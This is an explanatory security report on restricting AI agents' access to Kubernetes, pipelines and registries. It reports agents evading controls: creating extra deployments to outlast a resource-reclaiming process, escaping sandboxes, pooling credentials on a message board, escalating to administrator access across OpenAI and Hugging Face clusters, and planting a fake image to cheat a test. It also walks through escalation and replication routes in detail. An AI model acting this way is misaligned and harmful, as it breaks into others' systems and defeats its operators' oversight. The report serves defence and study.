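# Limiting AI agents' access to deployment and orchestration infrastructure

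## Containers, orchestrators and deployment tools, and how AI agents use them

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, letting it call tools and act on the results. Many agents write and run code, usually inside a container, which is an environment that limits what a program can see and use on the machine it runs on. Software companies also run their products in containers, and use many tools to build, start, replace and stop those containers. An agent that can use these tools may be able to loosen its own restrictions or start another program that has none. Limiting an agent's access to deployment and orchestration infrastructure means deciding which of these tools it may use, and enforcing that decision with controls the agent cannot change.

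In this report, a workload is any program that the infrastructure starts and keeps running, including AI agents. Deployment access is the authority to build, start, change or stop workloads.

### From source code to a running program

Suppose a developer at an online shop fixes how its website calculates delivery charges. She saves the change to a repository, where the team keeps its source code and the history of every edit. This starts a release pipeline, a series of automated steps that test, build and deploy the change. If the tests pass, the pipeline packs the program and the libraries and files it needs into an image. A machine can start many identical containers from one image.

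Images make checking easier because a team builds, tests and approves exactly the same package. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2017), counts this among the main benefits of containers. After approving the image, the team signs it and sends it to a registry, a central service that stores images for other machines to fetch. The signature protects the shop only if something verifies it before the image starts.

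On a single machine, a container engine such as Docker's can fetch the image and start a container from it. An organization with hundreds of machines uses an orchestrator, typically Kubernetes, to place and manage containers across all of them. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* describes a cluster as a set of worker machines, called nodes, and a control plane, which accepts and carries out changes to what runs.

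The pipeline sends the control plane's API server a description of the desired result, such as four running copies of an image. The API server stores the description in a database. A controller compares the description with what is running and creates any missing pods. A pod is one or more containers that start together on one node. A scheduler chooses a node for each pod based on the resources the pod needs and any restrictions on its placement. A program on that node, called the kubelet, starts the pod's containers through the container runtime, the software that runs them, and then checks that they stay up.

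The corrected website is now live, and nobody started it by hand. Killing one of its containers would not take it down for long, because the cluster would start a replacement to match the stored description. Anyone who can change that description therefore controls what runs. So does anyone who can alter the pipeline or replace the image in the registry, even without an account on the cluster.

### What a container isolates

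NIST's *Application Container Security Guide* defines application containers as operating-system virtualization combined with software packaging. The image is the packaging, and the kernel provides the virtualization. The kernel is the core of the operating system and gives every program on a machine its memory, files, network connections and processor time. It gives a program in a container a partial view of the machine, with its own file tree, process list and network interface. The program normally can't see other containers on the same machine.

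Containers on the same machine all share the host's kernel, whereas a virtual machine has its own. This matters when the code inside is untrustworthy, because a single flaw in the shared kernel can be enough for a program to get out, as Podala Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*. Superuser, an online publication of the OpenInfra community, reported in April 2026 on a panel of engineers who wanted agents in lightweight virtual machines for this reason. The founder of one such product sat on the panel, so its enthusiasm for this remedy should be discounted somewhat. Janet Kuo, a Kubernetes maintainer at Google, saw a narrower need for virtual machines than some of the other panelists did. In her view, an agent that only summarises text may be fine in an ordinary container, while one that runs generated code or shell commands needs the stronger boundary.

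A container's isolation from the host also depends on settings, which the engine applies when it starts the container. Any caller with the authority to request a privileged container can have the engine start one with most of that isolation turned off, without exploiting a kernel flaw.

### How a program gets authority

People log in to a cluster under their own names, while programs use service accounts, which are identities with their own permissions and credentials. A cluster is divided into named sections called namespaces, each of which might hold one team's workloads. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, every namespace comes with a default service account that has almost no permissions. Administrators can create other service accounts and give them roles that allow them, for example, to read certain records or create workloads.

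When a pod starts, Kubernetes by default places a token for the pod's service account inside it. Since version 1.22, these tokens have been short-lived and Kubernetes has renewed them automatically; earlier versions supplied permanent ones. A program in the pod attaches the token to each request it sends to the API server, which verifies the signature, expiry time and intended recipient before looking up what the account may do. The server does not check why the request was made. Any code in the pod that can read the token can act as the account, including code a language model has just written. Administrators can stop Kubernetes from adding tokens automatically, and there is little reason to leave this feature on for a pod that never needs to contact the API server.

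Systems outside the cluster can use service accounts too, and the Kubernetes project gives release pipelines as an example. A pipeline that deploys the shop's website needs an account with permission to change what runs in production, so its credential is one of the shop's more powerful ones.

### Model, harness and tools

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent with a sentence from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The large language model (LLM) produces only text. An ordinary program called the harness assembles the instructions and background material, sends them to the model and reads the reply. If the reply requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when it reaches a set limit or when the model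 signals that it has finished.

A tool may be as narrow as a weather lookup, but coding agents generally have a much broader one, the shell, which runs any command the model writes. An agent with a shell can use every program in its environment, including the command-line tools that control a cluster, and every credential those programs can find. If an agent has a shell, the other tools on its list are a poor guide to what it can do.

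Pirch and colleagues compare the harness to an operating system's kernel and the model to an untrusted user whose every request the kernel must check. The comparison assumes that the checks run where the model cannot interfere with them. In the four agents they examined, all general-purpose assistants that run on their users' own systems, the harness enforced file restrictions and processed incoming text at the same privilege level. They excluded coding agents, reasoning that vendors control those environments more tightly.

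Because the loop returns tool results to the model, text that an agent reads can influence what it does next. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in a web page, ticket or log file, which the agent then follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Podala Narasimha therefore assumes that an attacker may come to control every tool call an agent makes, and asks which limits would still hold.

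### Agents that run on infrastructure and agents that operate it

A coding agent in a container needs a place to edit files and run tests, but it doesn't need access to the infrastructure that provides the container. In March 2026 the Kubernetes project presented Agent Sandbox, a component then in development for such workloads. It gives each agent an isolated workspace that can sit idle for hours and resume where it stopped. Starting a new pod takes about a second, which is noticeable in a conversation, so the component can also keep a pool of workspaces ready. A user or a surrounding service claims a workspace from the pool using a prepared template, so the agent inside doesn't need permission to create anything in the cluster.

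Other agents are used to manage the infrastructure itself. A company may use one to investigate alerts, read logs, restart a failing service or propose a change to the cluster's configuration. Without any deployment access, the agent couldn't do the tasks that go beyond diagnosis, so the company has to decide how much access it needs and in what form. The agent can also be manipulated through what it reads. Podala Narasimha describes an agent that reads a log line written by a program under an attacker's control while diagnosing a fault, then acts on it with its own credentials.

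In practice, an agent can easily fit both kinds or move from one to the other. An operations agent often runs as a workload in the cluster it administers, so it may be able to edit its own workload description. A coding agent changes kind when a developer gives it deployment credentials to avoid deploying its work by hand.

### Why starting a workload confers so much authority

Whoever starts a workload chooses its image, which determines what code runs, and the service account it runs as, which determines its permissions. They also choose its mounts, which make stored files, disks or passwords available inside the container, and its network settings, which affect which other systems it can reach. A user or agent that can deploy workloads can therefore gain access that nobody granted it directly.

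Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that permission to create workloads in a namespace implicitly gives access to the secrets, configuration data and storage volumes there, since a pod can mount them. It also gives the permissions of every service account in the namespace, since a pod can run as any of them. If an administrator forbids an agent to read the shop's database password but lets it start workloads in the same namespace, the agent can start one that reads the password. An agent that can also start privileged pods can gain control of the node, and through it a way to reach other programs on that machine. The guide says that boundaries within a namespace "should be considered weak", and it advises operators to enforce limits on what a pod may request wherever they do not fully trust its creator.

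The underlying problem long predates containers. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) posed it as a question about one user: "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering it requires checking whether O'Hara has access, whether he can change the list of people who have access, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. For an agent with deployment access, the search must include every workload it could start and every identity it could give those workloads, which can lead far from the original permission.

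### Two meanings of "sandboxing"

People who say that an agent is in a sandbox may mean that its environment confines the code it runs, so that a faulty or malicious program cannot damage the host or read a neighbour's files. Or they may mean that the agent can command only certain outside systems, whatever its code does. Even strong confinement of code does not protect against a command that an outside system accepts. The panel that Superuser reported on was mostly concerned with confining code, and products sold as agent sandboxes tend to compete on that too.

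Suppose a coding agent works in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The microVM has no known flaw, and the agent cannot access the host's disk. A developer has also given the agent a token so it can test its work. The token belongs to a service account that may create workloads in the production namespace. The agent reads a bug report containing a planted instruction and asks the API server for a new workload with access to customer data. Because the token is valid and the account has permission, the cluster starts the workload on another machine. The data is exposed even though the microVM worked as designed, because no control limited what the agent could request from systems outside it.

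An agent that runs in an ordinary container without credentials has no authority over the cluster, but a kernel flaw could let its code escape onto the node. The Kubernetes project warns that unrestricted access to the host's files can expose other containers' data and the kubelet's credentials. Escaped code could therefore gain authority over the cluster. Podala Narasimha proposes both isolating the code and withholding credentials from the agent. Generated code runs in a sandbox with a kernel boundary and no service account token. The agent has no network route to the API server, and separate tool servers hold the credentials and make the permitted changes. The paper presents a design and includes no measurements of how well it resists attack.

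### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Most of the controls in this field descend from least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder stated in 1975. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or error can do. They added that having fewer privileged programs reduces unintended interactions among them and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. They offered their principles as warnings to look more closely at any design that departs from them, not as absolute rules.

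The rule is harder to apply to an agent than to a compiler or a payroll program, because an agent chooses its actions while it runs, so nobody can list in advance what the job requires. Podala Narasimha suggests granting permissions for each task instead of once for the whole product. An agent sent to find out why a service is slow would get only read access to that service and its logs, even if it had permission to restart services the day before.

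Even a program that holds exactly the privileges it needs may use them for the wrong person. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it using its own permission, although the user had no right to alter the file. The compiler had authority both from its own permission and from the user's, and it had no way to indicate which it was using for a given write.

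An operations agent that takes requests from a whole company is in the same position as the compiler. A junior employee can ask it for a change she isn't allowed to make herself, and the change will go through if the cluster checks only the agent's service account. Podala Narasimha proposes that the agent present the requester's authority along with its own, so that an action succeeds only if both allow it. This stops the employee from exceeding her permissions, but it helps less against instructions planted in a log line. Whoever planted them never made a request, and the model reads them while handling a request from someone else, who may be an administrator with wide permissions.

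Hardy favoured a different remedy, the capability, which is a reference that both identifies a particular object and grants permission to use it. The compiler would have held a capability for its statistics file, and the user would have had to supply one for the output file, but he had none for the billing records. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is a credential that works only for the service its user wants repaired. If the agent followed a planted instruction to change another service, the API server would reject the request.

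## What an agent could do if it could deploy software

### Calculating an agent's reach

Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara can be answered mechanically, given a list of what each identity may start, change and read. The answer is the agent's reach, meaning every identity the agent could end up acting as. The calculation starts with a set containing only the agent's own identity. It then adds every identity that a member of the set could obtain by starting a workload that runs as that identity, changing a workload that already does, or reading its credential. Each new identity brings its own permissions, so the search repeats over the larger set until a full pass adds nothing. It must eventually end because the set never shrinks and the organization has a limited number of identities. The agent's effective permissions are those of every identity in the final set.

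A hypothetical company has four identities: an agent, a build runner, a storage service and a cluster administrator. The agent is allowed to edit a build script in a repository. The build runner executes that script in the release pipeline and is allowed to start workloads in the production namespace under any service account there. One of those accounts belongs to the storage service, which can read all the company's backups. An old backup contains a credential for the cluster administrator that still works.

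| Pass | Identity added | Permission that adds it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Agent | Its own |
| 1 | Build runner | The agent can edit the script the build runner executes |
| 2 | Storage service | The build runner can start a workload that runs as the storage service |
| 3 | Cluster administrator | The storage service can read the backup containing the administrator's credential |
| 4 | None | None |

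An auditor who looked only at the agent's entry in the permission list would see the right to edit one file. Suppose the company stops the build runner from starting workloads as the storage service. The first pass still adds the build runner, but the second adds nothing, so the agent's reach falls from four identities to two, even though its own permissions haven't changed. If the company had deleted the old backup instead, the agent would have lost the administrator's identity but could still have read every other backup through the storage service.

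Removing a permission can also have no effect. If the agent could still read the storage service's password in a shared settings file, the first pass would add the storage service back to the set, and the second would add the administrator. So it is worth repeating the whole calculation after a change, even when its effect seems obvious.

In a Kubernetes cluster, Podala Narasimha would deny agents permission to run commands inside existing pods, read secrets, request service account tokens or edit roles, because each offers a direct path to wider authority. Editing roles lets an agent add permissions to an identity it already has rather than gain a new one, so the calculation should treat the agent as holding every permission it can grant.

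The result is a worst case in that it assumes the agent finds and takes every step. It can still be too small, because it leaves out software flaws, reviewers who approve changes without reading them, and forgotten credentials, such as the one in the backup. An agent can also do damage without gaining another identity. For example, if it is allowed to change how many copies of a service run, it can shut down the service by setting the number to zero.

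### Changing its own settings, limits, image or model

Self-modification means an agent changing its own code, settings, permissions, environment or model. The access this requires depends on where each of these is stored.

The harness's settings include its standing instructions, the tools it offers the model and the actions that require a person's approval. An agent can change them without deployment access if it can write to the place the harness loads them from, which on a developer's laptop may be an ordinary file in the project directory. An edit could remove an approval step or connect a new tool the next time the harness loads the file. It can't give the agent more authority than the harness's account has, but that account often has much more than the agent's tools were meant to expose. Operators can prevent such edits by keeping the settings where the agent cannot write.

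Limits on memory, processor time and network access are usually set outside the container. In a cluster, they are part of the workload's description or its namespace's rules, so to change them the agent has to send the API server a request under an identity with permission to update those records. An operations agent may have a good reason to raise a memory limit, such as a job that keeps running out of memory. Opening a network route can matter more, because it may let the agent reach a system that accepts a credential it already has but could not previously use.

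An agent could change its own image by editing the source code the pipeline builds it from, replacing the image in the registry, or changing its workload description to name a different image. A new image can contain a new harness, which would remove any check that ran in the old one. Restarting a container normally discards edits made inside it because the engine starts again from the image, but here that image would be the agent's version. A signature check would catch an image that the pipeline had not signed, but not one that the pipeline had built and signed from source the agent had edited.

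Changing the model takes the most access. The agent would need the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), training data, permission to start a training job on suitable hardware, and a way to make the harness use the retrained model. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the agent normally cannot access the weights, though it may be able to switch to another model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so hardware is the main obstacle there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that fine-tuning, a round of further training, can remove such a model's safety training. Restoring the agent's old settings would not reverse this. Few agents have this much access, but one whose ordinary work at an AI company includes launching training jobs may already have most of it.

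### Starting and changing other agents

An agent that can create workloads, or raise the number of copies of an existing one, can start copies of itself. If its model runs on a vendor's servers, a copy needs only the harness, the instructions and a key to the vendor's service. Stopping the original leaves the copies running. If the agent raised the number in the workload's stored description, the orchestrator will replace any copy that someone stops. The agent can also use copies to get around per-container limits. Ten containers with four gigabytes of memory each can use forty, unless a quota caps the namespace. Copies that use too many resources can disrupt critical services, a danger that *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes.

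An agent can start a second agent with wider permissions only if it can create workloads in a namespace that has a more powerful service account. The second agent authenticates as that account, so revoking the first agent's credential doesn't stop it. It also doesn't inherit the first agent's resource limits, unless the orchestrator imposes them on everything in the namespace. To shut both down, operators must know that the first started the second, which they can learn from the cluster's request log if they keep one.

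An agent that can update another agent's workload, or overwrite the image that workload starts from, can replace the other agent with a program of its choice. The replacement has the other agent's service account, network access and budget, and it appears in the cluster under a familiar name. It keeps running if operators shut down the agent that made the change. Restarting it won't bring back the original agent until someone restores the image.

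An agent that can write to shared instructions or stored notes from past sessions may influence the agents that read them, even without deployment access. Podala Narasimha lists this as a threat because injected text in long-term memory can affect later sessions. The text remains after its writer has stopped, and the agents that follow it use their own resources and permissions. The reach calculation leaves out this route because the writer never obtains another identity. A cautious analyst would add every agent that reads text the first agent can write. This will often overstate the danger, since a reader may ignore the text, but it is consistent with treating a successful prompt injection as full control of an agent.

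### Capability, opportunity and inclination

Whether an agent would do any of these things depends on its capability, opportunity and inclination. Capability is the skill to carry out the steps. Opportunity comes from the agent's surroundings, including its permissions, network routes and any credentials it can access. Inclination is its tendency to try, given its instructions and situation. The reach calculation covers only opportunity, so an agent with a very large reach may still lack the skill to replicate, or may have the skill and never try.

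METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a similar division in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. The report concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small groups of agents that ran without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make such groups highly robust. This is a judgment about what could have happened from mid-February to mid-March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, but they could redact that information, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it.

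Most published tests of replication measure capability. The testers create much of the opportunity to replicate and tell the agent what to attempt, so a high score is little evidence of whether the agent would try to replicate without being told to.

### Tests of whether agents can replicate

The longest series of results comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which uses RepliBench, a benchmark the institute published in 2025. RepliBench divides replication into obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, getting a copy to run on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. Its tasks are simplified versions of real ones, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in early 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten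 attempts on 15 of the benchmark's 20 task families.

The institute used 11 of the 20 evaluations to measure the trend over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. These scores don't measure how often a model could replicate from start to finish, because the benchmark scores its tasks separately and an agent would have to complete them in sequence. If each of four stages had an independent 60% chance of success, an agent would get through all of them about 13% of the time. The real stages also differ in difficulty, and the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to get a copy running and keep it running. A real agent could improve its chances by retrying some steps, but it would also have to avoid detection throughout. The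 institute considered success in real conditions unlikely.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed the quality of the research on models up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative". They based the rating on two studies with conflicting results. They read the RepliBench paper as evidence that models fell short of what replication requires, but in the study by Pan and colleagues, models replicated themselves without human help. Air and colleagues report a 70% success rate for one of those models, the open-weight Qwen2.5-32B, when the researchers gave it direct access to the target machine. The rating reflects the conflict between the studies and does not mean that replication is improbable. The results may differ partly because the tests gave models different amounts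 of access, and an agent with deployment access is closer to Pan's set-up in that respect.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence within a single run. They placed each agent in a container connected to a second one, which ran a web application with one deliberate weakness. The agent had to get into the second container, copy a model's weights, a harness and instructions there, and start the copied model. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. Like the paper, the table leaves refusals out of the success rate.

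| Model | Runs | Runs without refusal | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring capability, but it raises the success rates considerably. With refusals included, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 15% of its runs and the larger Qwen model in 7%. The refusals offer limited reassurance about what the models are inclined to do, because the Qwen models refused inconsistently and the wording of the task affected whether they refused.

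The researchers had the Claude and GPT models install the larger Qwen model instead of copying themselves, because their own weights were on their makers' servers. Claude Opus 4.6's 81% therefore measures how well it could set up a different model on a machine it had broken into. The Qwen models copied their own weights. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B made three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt. Each copy started the next, and they spread across four rented machines on three continents. In the repeated container tests, the larger Qwen model made a first copy in only 19% of the runs it did not refuse, while copies of it made a second in 9% and a third in 6%.

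The targets were easy to attack because they had no web application firewall or intrusion detection, and each stored a login for the underlying machine, which the researchers acknowledge is rare in real applications. The prompt also named the target. Every target had the graphics processors needed to run a model and, for the larger Qwen model, room for about 119 gigabytes of weights. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable machines with suitable processors would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test whether an agent could find them.

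An agent with deployment access may face few obstacles to copying itself. The organization already has the machines, the orchestrator will choose one, and the agent has a valid credential, so it doesn't need to break in. If its model runs on a vendor's servers, it doesn't have to move any weights either. Low success rates in tests that include a break-in are therefore poor evidence that an operations agent could not start copies of itself on its employer's cluster.

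The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, is cautious about the overall evidence on loss of control. It says that models showing relevant behaviours in laboratories typically fail in basic ways or get caught, and that current systems cannot combine several such capabilities over long periods in the real world. That assessment predates the July 2026 intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents escaped an evaluation and entered Hugging Face's systems, and it may now be too reassuring.

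### What agents did with a cluster

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested how agents built on 21 models used deployment access in a Kubernetes cluster. They ran ten trials per model in each of two scenarios. They gave the agent the standard command-line tool for controlling the cluster. In its instructions, they told the agent that it was a service running there and did not mention replication.

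In the first scenario, the service had more requests than it could handle, and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. Adding copies was a reasonable solution. The researchers recorded whether the agent succeeded and whether it made more copies than the task required, which they called overuse. Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 copies over its ten trials and never exceeded the requirement, while Qwen2.5-72B made 66 and exceeded it every time. Both models replicated successfully in every trial, so a test of capability alone would have given them the same score.

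In the second scenario, the agent was instructed to keep its service available while an automatic process kept reducing the number of copies to free resources. Adding copies to the existing deployment helped only temporarily. Some agents created a separate deployment that the process did not control. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in seven of ten trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had shown no overuse in the first scenario, showed it in seven trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 in nine.

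Zhang and colleagues interpret this as survival pressure overriding the models' safety training. An agent may also have created a second deployment simply by following orders too zealously, since the prompt told it to "take appropriate measures to ensure uninterrupted service availability" and set no limit on copies. The commercial models also did not copy themselves by the paper's own definition, which includes the weights, because they ran outside the cluster. The result still matters to an operator because the process that reclaimed resources was a control, and several agents used ordinary deployment access to get around it.

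The researchers also repeated the first scenario with four models, this time forbidding the agent to consume cluster resources. OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in two trials, down from nine. When the researchers added a threat of shutdown, it made copies in three, but a difference of one trial is far too small to show that the threat made it more willing to break the rule. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies altogether. According to the paper's text, the Claude models in general stopped, but its table shows Claude Sonnet 4 still making copies in all ten trials.

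A quota enforced by the cluster would have applied regardless of how each model read the instruction. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an earlier load-balancing test of this kind that did run under namespace quotas and role-based access controls. A quota prevents overuse only if it is close to what the task needs.

### Whether access matters for a well-behaved agent

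Someone running a well-behaved agent might object that how much access it has hardly matters. Companies give trusted engineers broad access because they don't expect them to abuse it, and so far there is little sign of agents trying to replicate for their own ends. The UK AI Security Institute had no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) likewise reported no known cases, outside artificial scenarios, of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. If that continues, restrictions on deployment access may mostly hinder useful work.

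This objection covers only one source of harm. The same METR report found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have done so. An agent with deployment access has more ways to overreach. For example, it can widen a workload's permissions to clear an error message, without aiming to keep them afterwards. Podala Narasimha's threat model also includes harm without an attacker, which he calls "benign failure". His example is a repair loop that repeatedly restarts or rescales a service. Suppose an agent adds copies of a slow website, the new copies overload the database, and the agent responds to the worse delays by adding still more. Each action is within its permissions and is aimed at the goal it was given.

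With prompt injection, the harmful aim comes from whoever planted the text. The agent's good disposition helps only if the agent recognizes the text as an attack, and Podala Narasimha cites benchmark studies in which agents remained susceptible even with defences built into the model. In the worst case, the attacker controls every tool call and can do whatever the agent can do.

An agent's inclinations are also hard to establish in advance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have looked very safe if tested only on Zhang and colleagues' first scenario. No one can test an agent in every situation it might meet, but an administrator can list and change its permissions today. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly argues to policymakers that the study of capabilities and propensities is too immature to act on, and recommends focusing on where an AI system operates, what tools and resources are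 available to it, and what it has permission to do.

An agent's inclinations still matter. A model that makes fewer mistakes and resists more injections will do less harm with the same access, and an operator could reasonably give more access to an agent that reads only trusted material and makes changes that are easy to reverse. But even a low error rate leads to frequent mistakes when an agent works quickly. An agent that makes one serious mistake in every ten thousand actions, and takes a thousand actions a day, will make one about every ten days. Such a mistake is a nuisance if the agent can only restart a single test service, but with the administrator's identity from the earlier example, the agent could take down the whole cluster.

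## The July 2026 intrusion at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to pass a hacking test. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face or given them permission to deploy anything. They gained that authority by moving from one credential or weakly protected service to the next, much as the agent in the four-identity example could have.

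Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. METR carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

### How OpenAI ran the evaluation

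The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. The program runs in a separate container from the agent, and the agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. The intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

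Each run had its own container with a shell, a browser and a package installer, but no direct internet access. Agents installed software through Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. OpenAI hosted its own copy, which fetched packages from outside for the containers. Some workloads could also view web pages through a centrally controlled cache. OpenAI managed these network limits separately from the container, so that code escaping the container would not automatically reach the internet.

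Many of the runs logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, which let them write files there. Containers isolated the agents from each other on the machine, but the agents all shared this service.

### Warnings from May to early July

The first signs appeared during training. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive that it could not reach. The agent tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch the files, and accidentally left a file on the service. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking other agents to upload a file it lacked. Others found such notes and added their own, using the login OpenAI had given them rather than a software flaw. By 26 May agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with information from these notes. An OpenAI team noticed the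 messages and the forbidden internet access around that time.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used another flaw to obtain an administrator's credential for Artifactory, and they later ran their own commands on the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and to the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised against stopping the run, saying it wasn't necessary. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and took it down. Responders discovered only after this outage that agents had controlled Artifactory as administrators.

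OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the functions the agents had exploited. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, but the containers could still reach a service with internet access. The earliest of the new runs that METR studied began at about 21:00 UTC that day, and according to OpenAI's timeline, an agent reached an outside website at 00:06.

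### From one worker to several clusters

On 8 July, agents started a new message board on the rebuilt Artifactory, which required only the minimal permissions for installing packages. The next day, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory.

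Agents also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to anyone, and used it as a base outside OpenAI. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which found that this base had no direct network path to Hugging Face's cluster. The agents instead got in through a normal feature of the site, which lets users upload datasets for programs called workers to process. On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early on 11 July, an agent used a malicious dataset to make a worker disclose its files, including production credentials. At 16:07 UTC, another agent ran the first command on a worker, and agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

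The workers ran in Kubernetes and had service accounts. From one worker, an agent gained control of the underlying node. Shortly before midnight, an agent used a worker's service account to read a credential belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. The credential let the agent list about 54 clusters and other destinations and gain access to one connected cluster. OpenAI's summary describes that access as administrator-equivalent, but the detailed account in the same report describes it as a read-only inventory. Read-only access would have let the agent learn a great deal about the cluster but not change what ran there, so "administrator" probably overstates what it gained.

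The agents did gain the authority to make changes in other clusters. Early on 12 July, one of them started a privileged container in another connected cluster, with access to the host machine's files, processes and network. A separate run created a pod in yet another cluster. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. This escalation happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

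On 13 July an agent used a stolen key to edit a private source repository and open a draft pull request, a proposed change that reviewers have not yet accepted. This triggered the repository's release pipeline, which ran code the agent had supplied. The change was never merged, released or deployed to production. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access that day, but by then the agents had taken service credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face later checked its container images and published packages and found no tampering.

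OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, after OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July.

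### What agents did inside OpenAI

OpenAI's responders found those files while investigating separate attacks on the company's own infrastructure. These attacks did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape an Artifactory container and take control of the node it ran on. In another run that day, agents based on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory's cache. The key material was still there after the earlier agents had been stopped, and the new agents used it to gain administrator access to Artifactory again.

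The agents then gained administrator access to a Kubernetes cluster and started a privileged container with access to its host's files. They obtained tokens for OpenAI's secrets store, its cloud identity service and the release pipeline of its research environment. According to OpenAI, they read 956 secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. They also created public load balancers, which pass internet traffic to the machines behind them. The load balancers may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal container infrastructure.

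A monitoring alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, before most of this happened. According to the timeline, the secrets were read at 14:43 and the privileged container followed at 16:35. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, three minutes after an agent solved its challenge in the intended way. They then removed six pods and 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and started rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage.

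### The substituted image

The closest recorded case to an agent trying to get its own software deployed elsewhere began at OpenAI on 9 July. An evaluation agent exploited a flaw in Artifactory's image cache to store an image it controlled under the name of a trusted one. A machine that requested the trusted image could then have received the agent's image and started a container from it. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any workload fetched or ran the image.

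The agent was trying to cheat on its task. If the container it had to attack started from the agent's image, the agent would control that container and could take the flag. The trusted name was not reserved for one agent's target, so another workload using it would also have run the agent's code, with that workload's permissions and network access. OpenAI's account describes no check that would have stopped this. The agent's code apparently never ran, because no container started from the image while it was in the cache.

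METR also found that agents had built easier versions of many target programs and seemed to have loaded them into the cache, but it never saw Artifactory serve one in place of the original. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, since an image can be in a cache without anything fetching it. The agents had no way to make the system restart their targets. Some volunteered to crash their own targets to see whether the modified version would start instead, although this would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks if it didn't.

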